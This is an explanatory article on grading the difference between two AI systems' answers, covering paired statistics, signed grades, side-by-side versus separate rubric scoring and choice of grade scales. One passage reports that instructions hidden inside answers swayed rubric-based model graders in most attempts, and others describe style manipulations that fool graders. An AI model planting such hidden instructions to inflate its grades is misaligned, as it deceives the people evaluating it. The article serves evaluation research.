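# Grading the Difference Between Two Model Answers: Signed Grades, and Why They Give Order but Not Distance

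## Two systems, the same questions, one rubric

Evaluators often compare two AI systems by giving them the same questions and grading their answers against the same written criteria. The systems may be two language models, an old and a new version of one model, or one model running under two different sets of instructions. For each question, the evaluator records which system did better and roughly by how much, usually in a phrase such as "somewhat better" or "much worse". Companies use these comparisons to choose between products, and developers use them to decide whether to release an update.

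Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants, A and B, to answer its customers' questions. Its staff write 20 prompts, and both systems answer all of them. Each prompt is an *item*, a question or task given to both systems. The *rubric* is the set of written criteria for grading the answers, and it stays the same for both systems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes a sample grading prompt with a rubric that would suit the company. It grades accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, each from 1 to 5. Adding the four marks gives each answer a total between 4 and 20.

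Other rubrics are checklists. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of weighted yes-or-no criteria. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, and the answer with the higher score wins. The design rules for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with rubrics and model graders, require each criterion to be unambiguous, to test exactly one aspect of the answer, and to be independent of the other criteria. Independence matters in a comparison because if two criteria penalise the same missing fact, that fact counts twice, and the difference between the systems grows even though neither answer has got worse.

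The *grader* is the person or language model that applies the rubric. The same grader should mark both systems, because graders differ in how generous they are. *CyclicJudge* (2026) measured these differences among language models. On MindEval, a benchmark of ten-turn therapy sessions, each grader's constant leniency or severity was the largest source of variation, exceeding the variation between scenarios and between repeated answers by an order of magnitude. If a lenient grader marked A and a severe one marked B, A would gain an advantage unrelated to its answers. When one grader marks both, a constant leniency adds the same amount to each score and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

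That difference, A's score on an item minus B's, is the *score gap*. If A gets 17 and B gets 14, the score gap is +3. A *signed grade* is a coarser, ordered category that records which system did better on the item and how strongly. The company uses five, always for A relative to B: much better, somewhat better, same, somewhat worse and much worse. A grader can derive a signed grade from two scores, or read both answers together and judge the difference directly.

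### Why the comparison goes item by item

Instead of using the score gaps, the company could average each system's 20 scores and compare the two averages. The difference between the averages would equal the average score gap, but the two methods justify different levels of confidence in the result. Three invented items show why.

| Item | A's score | B's score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | 19 | 17 | +2 |
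| Explain a disputed charge | 13 | 12 | +1 |
| Plan a data migration | 8 | 6 | +2 |

A's and B's scores each range over 11 points because some of the questions are much harder than others. The gaps between their scores on each question range over only one point. The last column shows a small and fairly steady lead for A, which is hard to see in the two columns of scores because the results vary widely and overlap.

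*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point with exams. Suppose one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's. The second may have had an easier exam. The ten-point difference would mean more if both had taken the same exam.

The algebra is short. The variance of a set of scores, written Var, is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The covariance, written Cov, measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. It equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. For the score gap,

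Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Suppose each system's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.6, and there are 100 questions. The variance of the score gap is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. The standard error of the average gap, which is how much it would typically vary if the company drew new sets of questions, is √(0.8/100) = 0.089. If each system had answered a different set of 100 questions, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be √(2/100) = 0.141. The company would then need 250 questions per system to reduce it to 0.089.

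When the two variances are equal, the share of variance that pairing removes equals the correlation, which is 60% in this case. If the correlation is zero, pairing removes nothing, and if it is negative, the paired comparison is noisier than the unpaired one.

Paired comparison is a long-established statistical method. For language models, the advice to use it goes back to Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which recommended computing the standard error from question-level differences. Miller called the gain in precision "free", since two models usually do poorly on some of the same questions. However, one of Miller's worked figures is wrong. For two models with a correlation of 0.5, Miller says the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives a half, from 1/6 to 1/12. The error also affects a much-quoted rule of thumb. Miller calculates that an evaluation needs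 969 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, and so recommends at least 1,000. With the corrected variance, the same calculation gives about 727, which is still far more than twenty items.

A correlation of 0.6 looks somewhat high. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of models in which questions they got right. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to the variance of one model's scores alone, which implies a correlation near 0.5 if the two models' variances are equal. The standard error in the worked example would be 0.100 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.110 at 0.4. These correlations come from questions with right and wrong answers, and Wang warns that the findings may not carry over to other kinds of evaluation. Rubric scores on open-ended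 answers may not correlate to the same degree, but the company can calculate the correlation from its own data.

Pairing also changes fewer significance results than the formula might suggest. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six small models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing the scores by question reduced the standard error of a difference from about 0.016 to 0.0128, which corresponds to a correlation a little under 0.4. Yet the number of significant differences was 5 out of 15 both with and without pairing. The benefit was clearer in a single test across all six models, where accounting for the shared questions lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

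### What pairing leaves in

Pairing removes only the variation that the two systems share. A language model can give a different answer each time it is given the same prompt, and this noise is separate for each system. Wang found that in paired comparisons it usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Collecting several answers per question and averaging their scores reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

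*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) shows how much noise can remain when a grader judges the answers. The study compared two sets of answers from the same model to 220 prompts, so the true average difference was zero by construction. The observed average was close to zero, at −0.05, but the judged differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94 on the study's scale. A graded difference on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the systems. With the same spread and only 20 prompts, the standard error of the average would be 0.21.

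Part of that noise comes from the grader. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in scores from language-model graders was noise within the same question, and the rest reflected stable differences between questions. Repeating the grading and averaging the scores would reduce this noise.

Adding items does not shrink the error that comes from the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions, since the same grader and wording apply to every item. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications because they ignored these choices. In Messing's safety example, general differences between graders made up 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular answers another 16.7%. Pairing the answers under a single grader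 removes the effect of a constant leniency, but not of a grader's preference for system A's style.

The items may also carry less information than their number suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems and measured how much a model's average score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 different templates and 9.2 with ten variants each of ten templates. Suppose the company's 20 prompts were really five rewordings each of four complaints. If the rewordings were as similar as Qiu's variants, which had a correlation of 0.74 within a template, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.74, or roughly 4, and the 20 prompts would count as about five independent ones. Programming tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of only 0.037, at which the 20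 prompts would count as about 17. These correlations describe one system's scores, and score gaps may cluster less, so the company should apply the correction to the gaps.

Small question sets can make error bars unreliable even when the items are independent. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that, on a real benchmark of 20 questions, the standard error bars sometimes ran past 100% or shrank to zero width. In their simulations of paired comparisons with right-or-wrong scoring, the standard intervals for small sets contained the true difference less often than they should have. The formula for Var(A − B) still holds with 20 items, but the usual step from a standard error to a 95% interval relies on a large sample.

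All of this assumes that the company cares about more than these 20 prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish performance on a benchmark's questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates for the wider universe need wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. According to NIST, some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider universe. A company choosing an assistant for future customers wants to know how it performs on the wider universe.

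### Order, distance and the company's 20 grades

The variance formula squares differences between scores, so it treats those differences as distances. Whether signed grades can be treated the same way depends on what kind of scale they form.

Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal scale*, one whose values show only order. The runner in first place finished ahead of the runner in second, but the lead could be a hundredth of a second or a minute, and the gap between first and second need not match the gap between second and third. Any recoding that keeps the order is equally valid, so relabelling the places 1, 5 and 40 would lose no information.

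Degrees Celsius form an *interval scale*, on which equal numerical steps stand for equal differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Converting to Fahrenheit changes both, giving 50, 68 and 86, and the two steps remain equal. On an interval scale it makes sense to say that one difference is twice another. On an ordinal scale it does not. (The distinction comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who set it out in 1946.)

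The company's grader has now been through all 20 items and recorded these grades for A relative to B:

| Signed grade | Items |
|---|---|
| Much better | 1 |
| Somewhat better | 9 |
| Same | 3 |
| Somewhat worse | 2 |
| Much worse | 5 |

A did better than B on ten items and worse on seven. But the grader saw a large difference on only six items, and B did better on five of those. Averaging the grades to decide which system did better overall would require a number for each category, and the grader supplied only words.

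## Scoring each answer separately or comparing the two side by side

The company's grader could have produced those 20 grades in two ways. In *separate scoring*, the grader scores each answer without seeing the other, and the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. In a *side-by-side comparison*, the grader reads both answers and judges which is better and by how much. The choice of method can change the result, because a grader that gives two answers the same score separately will often rate one higher when it sees both.

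### How each procedure works

To score the answers separately, the evaluator gives the grader a question, the rubric and A's answer. The grader marks each criterion and adds up the marks. The evaluator then does the same with B's answer in a fresh session, so that the first answer cannot influence the second score. Finally, the evaluator uses a rule set in advance to convert the difference between the scores into a signed grade.

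To compare two answers side by side, the evaluator gives the grader the question, the rubric and both answers, without naming the systems. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) includes a typical instruction to consider every criterion in the rubric, decide which answer is better overall, and reply with A, B or a tie. For a signed grade, the evaluator gives the grader more replies to choose from. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offered five, from "significantly better" for one answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. They ran every comparison in both orders because an answer's position can sway the grader.

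The evaluator also has to tell the grader what "same" means. Suppose A's answer is more accurate and B's is more concise. A grader might call them the same because the two advantages cancel out, or because the rubric doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* also tried a stricter instruction, under which an answer wins only if at least one criterion favours it and none favours its rival. Everything else is a tie, and the grader must not infer weights. Under the ordinary instruction, a grader facing such a trade-off has to supply its own weights, which the evaluator never sees. In separate scoring, the weights are visible as the points in the rubric.

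With two systems and a language model as grader, the two procedures take about the same amount of work. Twenty items need 40 separate scores or 20 comparisons, which become 40 if the evaluator runs each comparison in both orders. The difference grows as systems are added. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that the work of scoring grows with the number of texts, while the work of comparing every pair grows with the square of that number. Ten systems need ten scores per item but 45 comparisons, although the evaluator can compare a sample of the pairs instead.

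Human graders compare two answers much faster than they score each one separately. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed lawyers grading legal documents. The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one document against a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare two. Scoring both documents in a pair would therefore take roughly five times as long as comparing them.

Side-by-side grading is quicker, but it doesn't record how good either answer is. In the earlier example, A beat B by 19 to 17 on resetting a password and by 8 to 6 on planning a data migration. A side-by-side grader might record "somewhat better" both times, and the company would not learn that neither assistant can plan a migration. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, partly addressed this by letting annotators choose "Neither response is valid".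 That option identifies pairs in which both answers are hopeless, but not pairs in which both are merely poor.

Separate scoring keeps the level. What it loses is any difference too small to move the score.

### Why separate scores tie

Language models tend to use only a few of the available scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. When two answers to the same prompt were of similar quality, GPT-5 gave them equal scores 66.5% of the time, while their reference labels tied only 16.1% of the time. Licht and colleagues found the same clustering on a scale from 1 to 9. One Llama model rating the negativity of political advertisements gave most of them either a 1 or an 8, which did not match the scores derived from human comparisons.

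Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score answers to 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had two answers, one of which GPT-4 had already preferred. Some models gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. The researchers think this is probably because most answers look strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

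A finer scale seems the obvious cure. Girrbach and colleagues ran the test on a five-point and a ten-point scale, and reported agreement with GPT-4 both with and without ties counted as correct. The share of ties and of wrong orderings follows by subtraction:

| Grader and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
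| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With the longer scale, Llama's share of ties fell by about 15 points, while its share of correct orderings rose by 11 points and wrong ones by 4. InternLM's ties fell by 35 points, but its correct and wrong orderings rose almost equally, as they would if it had broken the ties at random. So a finer scale helps only if the grader can already detect the difference between the two answers.

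A tie is also less harmful than a wrong choice. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether graders can tell when an assistant appropriately uses what it knows about a user. It contains 403 pairs in which one answer is right and the other has a known error. When five graders scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they put the right answer ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and put the wrong one ahead in only about 1%. When they compared the answers side by side, they chose correctly in 89.0% of pairs and wrongly in the other 11%. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, separate scoring gets 81%, and the advantage of comparison falls from 26 points to 8. An evaluator who can accept undecided pairs might reasonably prefer separate scoring.

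### What a side-by-side comparison recovers

An undecided item is a loss if the grader could have decided it. To find out whether it could, researchers have collected separate scores and side-by-side comparisons for the same pairs of answers.

HelpSteer2-Preference was an early large example with human graders. Three to five annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. When the helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that comparing answers lets annotators make finer distinctions.

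The 45.5% is weaker evidence than it looks. Annotators had no "same" option, so they had to pick a side even if they saw no difference. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result. If annotators had tossed coins between "slightly better" for one answer and "slightly better" for the other, three annotators would all agree 25% of the time, which would count as a consistent preference. At least three would agree 62.5% of the time with four annotators, and always with five. Coin tosses could therefore produce 45.5% or more. The 0.90 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the same people gave both kinds of grade, one straight after the other.

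Landesberg's test is more convincing because it checks the preferences against outside labels. GPT-5 graded 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models. It graded each pair twice, once by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two side by side, with ties allowed.

| | Separate scoring | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
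| Agreement with reference labels, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties correctly. When GPT-5 scored the answers separately, it gave both the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. When it compared them side by side, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of those choices were right, compared with the 50% expected from chance. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores didn't reflect.

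Landesberg gives reasons not to generalise too far. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately bad. Even if GPT-5 got all of these right with both methods, leaving them out would only lower the two tie-adjusted figures to roughly 57% and 79%, so they do not explain the gap. A more serious limit is that comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer when GPT-5 had to pick the best of four answers on a fixed budget.

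Comparison can also reveal differences between whole systems. Zhong and colleagues graded 15 language models both ways, using the same six criteria, on tasks that asked the models to form hypotheses from inconclusive evidence. The models' average scores on the five-point scale differed by less than one point. The comparisons separated the models clearly and put some of them in a different order. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) adjusted how strongly a model expressed certain values. Comparisons favoured the adjusted answers 55–65% of the time, but scores from 0 to 10 were almost unrelated to the size of the adjustment.

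### The lawyers' comparisons and the length of the documents

The evidence from human experts is more mixed. Yang and colleagues asked 51 lawyers to grade work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a contract. Claude Opus 4.6 had written every document, with instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate, so the intended order was known. Each lawyer switched methods from one task to the next, either scoring the task's three documents against an expert rubric or comparing all three pairs.

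The side-by-side judgments matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The difference was 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The rubric scores did poorly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties.

However, the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had the weaker document in each pair rewritten to reverse which one was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of these altered pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the side-by-side advantage above chance was associated with length. That advantage was 16.9 points above the 50% expected by chance, so removing 66% of it would leave about 5.7 points and put side-by-side comparison at 55.7%, hardly better than the rubric. This calculation may subtract too much, since a thorough legal analysis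 often has to be long. It also assumes that extra length helps a document as much as missing length hurts it.

The lawyers also changed two things at once. They compared documents instead of scoring each one separately, and they gave an overall preference instead of using the rubric. The company's grader would use the same rubric either way. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, a side-by-side grader that was given the rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric grading on US law exams. The review calls comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers.

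Like the lawyers, all eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as graders recovered the intended order better by comparing documents than by scoring them separately. For GPT-5.4, though, this was partly because the rubric's penalties cancelled the extra points that better documents earned. Removing the penalties substantially improved its rubric results, so some of the apparent weakness of separate scoring may come from the particular rubric used.

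### Graders that favour particular systems

The choice of procedure also affects how much a grader's liking for one system's answers can distort the result. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this liking limits an evaluation, using 350,000 judgments. With one grader and an unlimited number of items, the reliability of the systems' average scores cannot exceed

σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

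where σ²ₛ is the variance between systems and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance that comes from individual graders favouring or disfavouring particular systems.

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, the limit for separate scoring was 0.798 with six current graders and 0.600 with a wider panel that included a weak grader and an outdated one. The limit for side-by-side comparison was 0.986. These limits mean that variance from graders' individual preferences was about 25% of the true variance between systems when the six current graders scored answers separately, and about 1.4% in side-by-side comparison. But in the comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

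A limit of 0.986 means that different graders would rank the systems in nearly the same way, but not that the ranking would be right. If every grader preferred longer answers, they would agree very well, and their shared preference would count as a difference between the systems.

Better instructions also narrow the gap. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's grading template, which has a ten-point scale and reference answers, the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. An evaluator who has to score answers separately should probably improve the rubric before adding items.

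### When comparison exaggerates a difference

The two procedures often contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found conflicts in 23.32% of pairs when Llama 3.1 70B was the grader. It counted a conflict when the grader preferred the answer with the lower score, preferred one of two answers with equal scores, or called a tie when the scores differed. The procedures produce opposite winners only in the first case, so that happened in at most 23.32% of pairs.

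*The Coin Flip Judge?* shows how hard such conflicts are to interpret. Two small OpenAI models graded 29 pairs of answers, 50 times by each procedure. On a ten-point scale, the average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other. The graders still picked winners when they compared the answers side by side. The paper concludes that comparison amplifies weak or non-existent differences. But the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, close to the top of the scale, where scores bunch together and real differences can disappear. Without an outside standard, we can't tell whether the graders picked winners among equally good answers or their separate scores missed a real difference.

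Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested both methods on pairs of answers for which the correct grade was known. They used prompts with formatting rules that a computer can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. For each prompt, they took an answer that obeyed every rule and rewrote it to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, without breaking any rule. They told the graders to judge only the formatting, so the correct grade was a tie. Four open models gave a tie 85–93% of the time when they scored each answer separately, and 2–7% when they compared the two side by side.

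Equal scores alone are weak evidence, since a grader that gave every answer a 5 would also produce them. To check that separate scoring could detect real faults, Tripathi and colleagues also broke one, two or three of the formatting rules in one answer. Both procedures usually identified that answer as the worse one. When the faulty answer was also made more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two rules, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before.

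In another test, researchers added one of the three distracting features to answers that a grader had rejected. The grader then preferred the altered answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers side by side and in 9% when it scored each separately. This matters to a company choosing an assistant because competing systems often differ in tone and length as well as substance.

An earlier study suggests that the danger depends on the answers and on the grader. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both procedures on ordinary answers and on adversarial ones, which look polished but fail to follow the instructions. These are the percentages of pairs on which the grader agreed with people:

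| Answers and grader | Separate scoring | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GPT-4o | 52 | 69 |
| Adversarial, GPT-3.5 | 52 | 36 |
| Adversarial, GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 68 |
| Adversarial, GPT-4o | 88 | 86 |

Side-by-side comparison did much better than separate scoring on ordinary answers and worse on adversarial ones, but the adversarial gap shrank from 16 points to 2 as the grader improved. All these models are now old, and a current grader may do better. Two other studies found that stronger graders gain more from seeing both answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that GPT-4o did better when comparing answers side by side, while smaller models often did better when scoring them separately. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) found that comparisons were 7 to 10 points more accurate than scores, with the larger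 gap for the stronger grader. But Yu's grader was close to chance when choosing between two failures of nearly equal quality.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong side-by-side choices. In 64 of them, the grader had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer before choosing it anyway. They therefore had the grader assess each answer separately in writing, then compare the two with both assessments in view. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4o-mini improved from 68% to 78%, level with separate scoring. On the ordinary pairs it lost about three points, while GPT-4o lost nothing. The method needs an extra call for each answer, but the evaluator can reuse the assessment in later comparisons.

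Separate scoring can also be manipulated. *SoK* cites one study in which instructions hidden inside an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts on average, and another in which comparison resisted adversarial phrases better than scoring did. Tripathi and colleagues tested distracting changes of style, but a grader that ignores style may still follow hidden instructions.

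### Breaking ties with the grader's probabilities

There is a way to get finer scores without showing the grader both answers. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each score it might write. Normally the evaluator sees only the score that comes out. Some models also make the probabilities available, and the evaluator can use them to calculate an expected score:

expected score = Σ s × P(s)

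In words, multiply each possible score by its probability and add the results. Suppose the grader gives A's and B's answers these probabilities:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 4 | 3.7 |

The most likely score is 4 for both answers. A's expected score is 0.6 higher because the grader put most of the remaining probability on scores above 4 for A and below 4 for B.

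Wang, Zhang and Choi compared a judge model's most likely score with its expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across several models, datasets and grading formats. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known preferences, and its expected scores picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues combined expected scores with a longer scale, and conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Licht and colleagues found that weighting scores by probability improved their measurements more than switching to comparisons did.

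The method can't be used when a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, and some models' probabilities are poor guides to quality, as Girrbach and colleagues found with one Qwen model. Written reasoning also makes the probabilities less informative, because a grader that has reasoned its way to a 4 puts nearly all the probability on 4. With GPT-4o on RewardBench, reasoning first cut the spread of the probabilities by more than half. This is a drawback for rubric grading, where the evaluator usually wants the grader to work through the criteria before scoring.

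The more basic problem is that an expected score treats the gaps between scores as distances. Suppose the grader is certain that A's answer deserves a 4, and gives B's answer a 50% chance of a 3 and a 50% chance of a 5. Both expected scores are 4. Relabelling the top score from 5 to 7 keeps the scores in the same order but raises B's expected score to 5, so B wins. Relabelling it to 4.5 also keeps the order but lowers B's expected score to 3.75, so A wins. If the scores show only order, all three labellings are equally valid, and the winner depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

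Another method uses only the order of the scores. If one score is drawn for each answer from the grader's probabilities, the *probability of superiority*, as Wang, Zhang and Choi define it, is the chance that A's score is higher minus the chance that B's is higher. In the previous example it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, a tie under any relabelling that keeps the order. In the table above it is 0.51 in A's favour. Using only the order loses little accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested both methods with two graders on two datasets, and the results were always within half a point of each other.

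The probability of superiority shows which answer is ahead and how confident the grader is, but not how far ahead the answer is. If the grader were certain that A deserved a 5 and B a 4, the probability would be 1, and it would still be 1 if B deserved a 1. It therefore can't separate "somewhat better" from "much better" on its own. Expected scores almost never tie exactly, so an evaluator who compares them has to decide how small a gap still counts as "same".

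### Choosing a procedure

The choice depends mainly on what the evaluator needs to know.

| Purpose | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|
| Decide which of two systems gives better answers when they are close | Side by side, in both orders |
| Decide whether either system is good enough to use | Separate scoring |
| Find out which criteria a system fails | Separate scoring, with the marks for each criterion kept |
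| Check clear rules, such as formatting or factual correctness | Separate scoring |
| Compare many systems, or add new ones later | Separate scoring, or comparison of a sample of pairs |
| Compare systems whose answers differ greatly in tone or length | Separate scoring, or separate assessments followed by a comparison |

The researchers broadly agree on when to use each method. Zhong and colleagues rank models by comparison and use rubric scores to diagnose their weaknesses. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping rubrics where someone may later need to check why a document got its grade. Tripathi and colleagues prefer separate scores for correctness and instruction-following, and warn against forced choices when most pairs are nearly equal. The researchers disagree mainly about close pairs. Landesberg's results suggest that a strong grader breaks most ties correctly, while Tripathi and colleagues'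 results suggest that it may break them based on style. Both can be true, since Landesberg's pairs often contained a real difference, while Tripathi and colleagues designed theirs to have none.

The company wants to know which assistant is better and whether the better one is good enough. With only 20 items, it can use both procedures. It could get the signed grades from side-by-side comparisons, in which the grader has the rubric and may answer "same", and use separate scores to find items on which both assistants do badly. If the two procedures give opposite winners on an item, a staff member should read both answers. If the separate scores tie but the grader prefers one answer in the comparison, the company should check whether that answer is simply longer or more confident.

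## Choosing the categories and the cut points

The company uses five grades, from much better to much worse, but it could have used three or seven, left out "same", or given wins more grades than losses. If it works from separate scores, it also has to decide how large a score gap each grade requires. The company should make these choices before it grades anything, because afterwards it can merge two categories but can't split one without grading the items again.

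### Scales already in use

Several benchmarks publish their scales, and a new evaluation can borrow one. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used five grades, with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, to compare language models on 1,024 difficult requests from real users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) also used five grades for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts on which a grader compares each model with an older GPT-4. HelpSteer2-Preference, the NVIDIA dataset described earlier, has six grades and no "same". *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also used six grades when collecting preferences from several model graders in order to combine them.

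The oldest scale in the table comes from telephone engineering. In Recommendation P.800, from 1996, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) describes a test in which people hear two speech samples and rate the second against the first in seven categories.

| Scale | Grades | "Same" | Codes | Strength ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, from Lin and colleagues | Much or slightly better, same, slightly or much worse | Allowed, "sparingly" | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 | 2 |
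| Arena-Hard, from Li and colleagues | The same five, in slightly different words | Allowed | A strong win counts as three slight wins | 3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, from Wang and colleagues | Slightly better, better or much better, for either answer; neither valid | Forbidden | −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3; −100 for neither valid | 3 |
| CARE, from Zhao and colleagues | Slightly better, clearly better or far superior, for either answer | Forbidden | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, later shifted to run from −3 to 3 | 3 |
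| P.800, from the ITU | Much better, better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse, worse, much worse | Allowed | 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 | 3 |

The *strength ratio* is how many times more a "much better" counts than a "somewhat better" (or "slightly better") under a given coding. WildBench and Arena-Hard have almost the same labels but different ratios. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the announcement of Arena-Hard, explains that a big loss should lower a model's score more than a small one, and reports that this weighting helped to separate the models. Arena-Hard's scoring code counts a strong win as three wins by default.

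Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a published table of such judgments for 72 models, uses a different coding. Its values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, as they would if an evaluator coded the five grades as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averaged the scores from the two orders. On that coding, a strong win is twice as far from a tie as a slight one. The labels don't show whether a ratio of 2 or 3 is right, and the choice can change which system scores higher.

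The direction of the codes also varies. In HelpSteer2-Preference, CARE and P.800, a higher code favours the second answer or sample. In WildBench, it favours the model under test, whether that model's answer came first or second. An evaluator who borrows data or software should check the direction first.

### How many categories

With only better, same and worse, the company's 20 grades would be 10 better, 3 same and 7 worse. Those counts would show that A won more items, but not that B won five of the six items with a large difference. Five is the smallest number of categories that allows "same" and separates large differences from small ones in both directions.

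A seven-category scale adds a moderate step between slight and strong, and people seem to use it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 33% of the combined preferences were slight and 22% were zero. The mean and standard deviation reported by Wang and colleagues imply that about 28% were moderate and 17% strong. However, each combined preference is a rounded average of three people's choices, so some moderate grades probably come from annotators who were split between slight and strong.

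Model graders may not use every category. LMSYS compared two graders and found that Claude 3 Opus rated one answer "significantly better" than another much less often than GPT-4 Turbo did. Both models are old, but a newer grader could do the same, and a grader that avoids the extreme labels reduces five categories to three. The company can check for this by running its grader on some spare pairs and counting each label. But a label may be rare only because the two versions of the model being compared seldom differ by much.

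The number of items matters too. With seven categories, the company's 20 items would average fewer than three in each. Five categories are enough for a test of that size.

### Whether to allow "same"

Evaluators who forbid ties usually want the grader to look harder. Wang and colleagues left out "same" to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them examine small differences. In CARE, the grader must choose "slightly better" for one side when two answers are very close, and any other reply is invalid.

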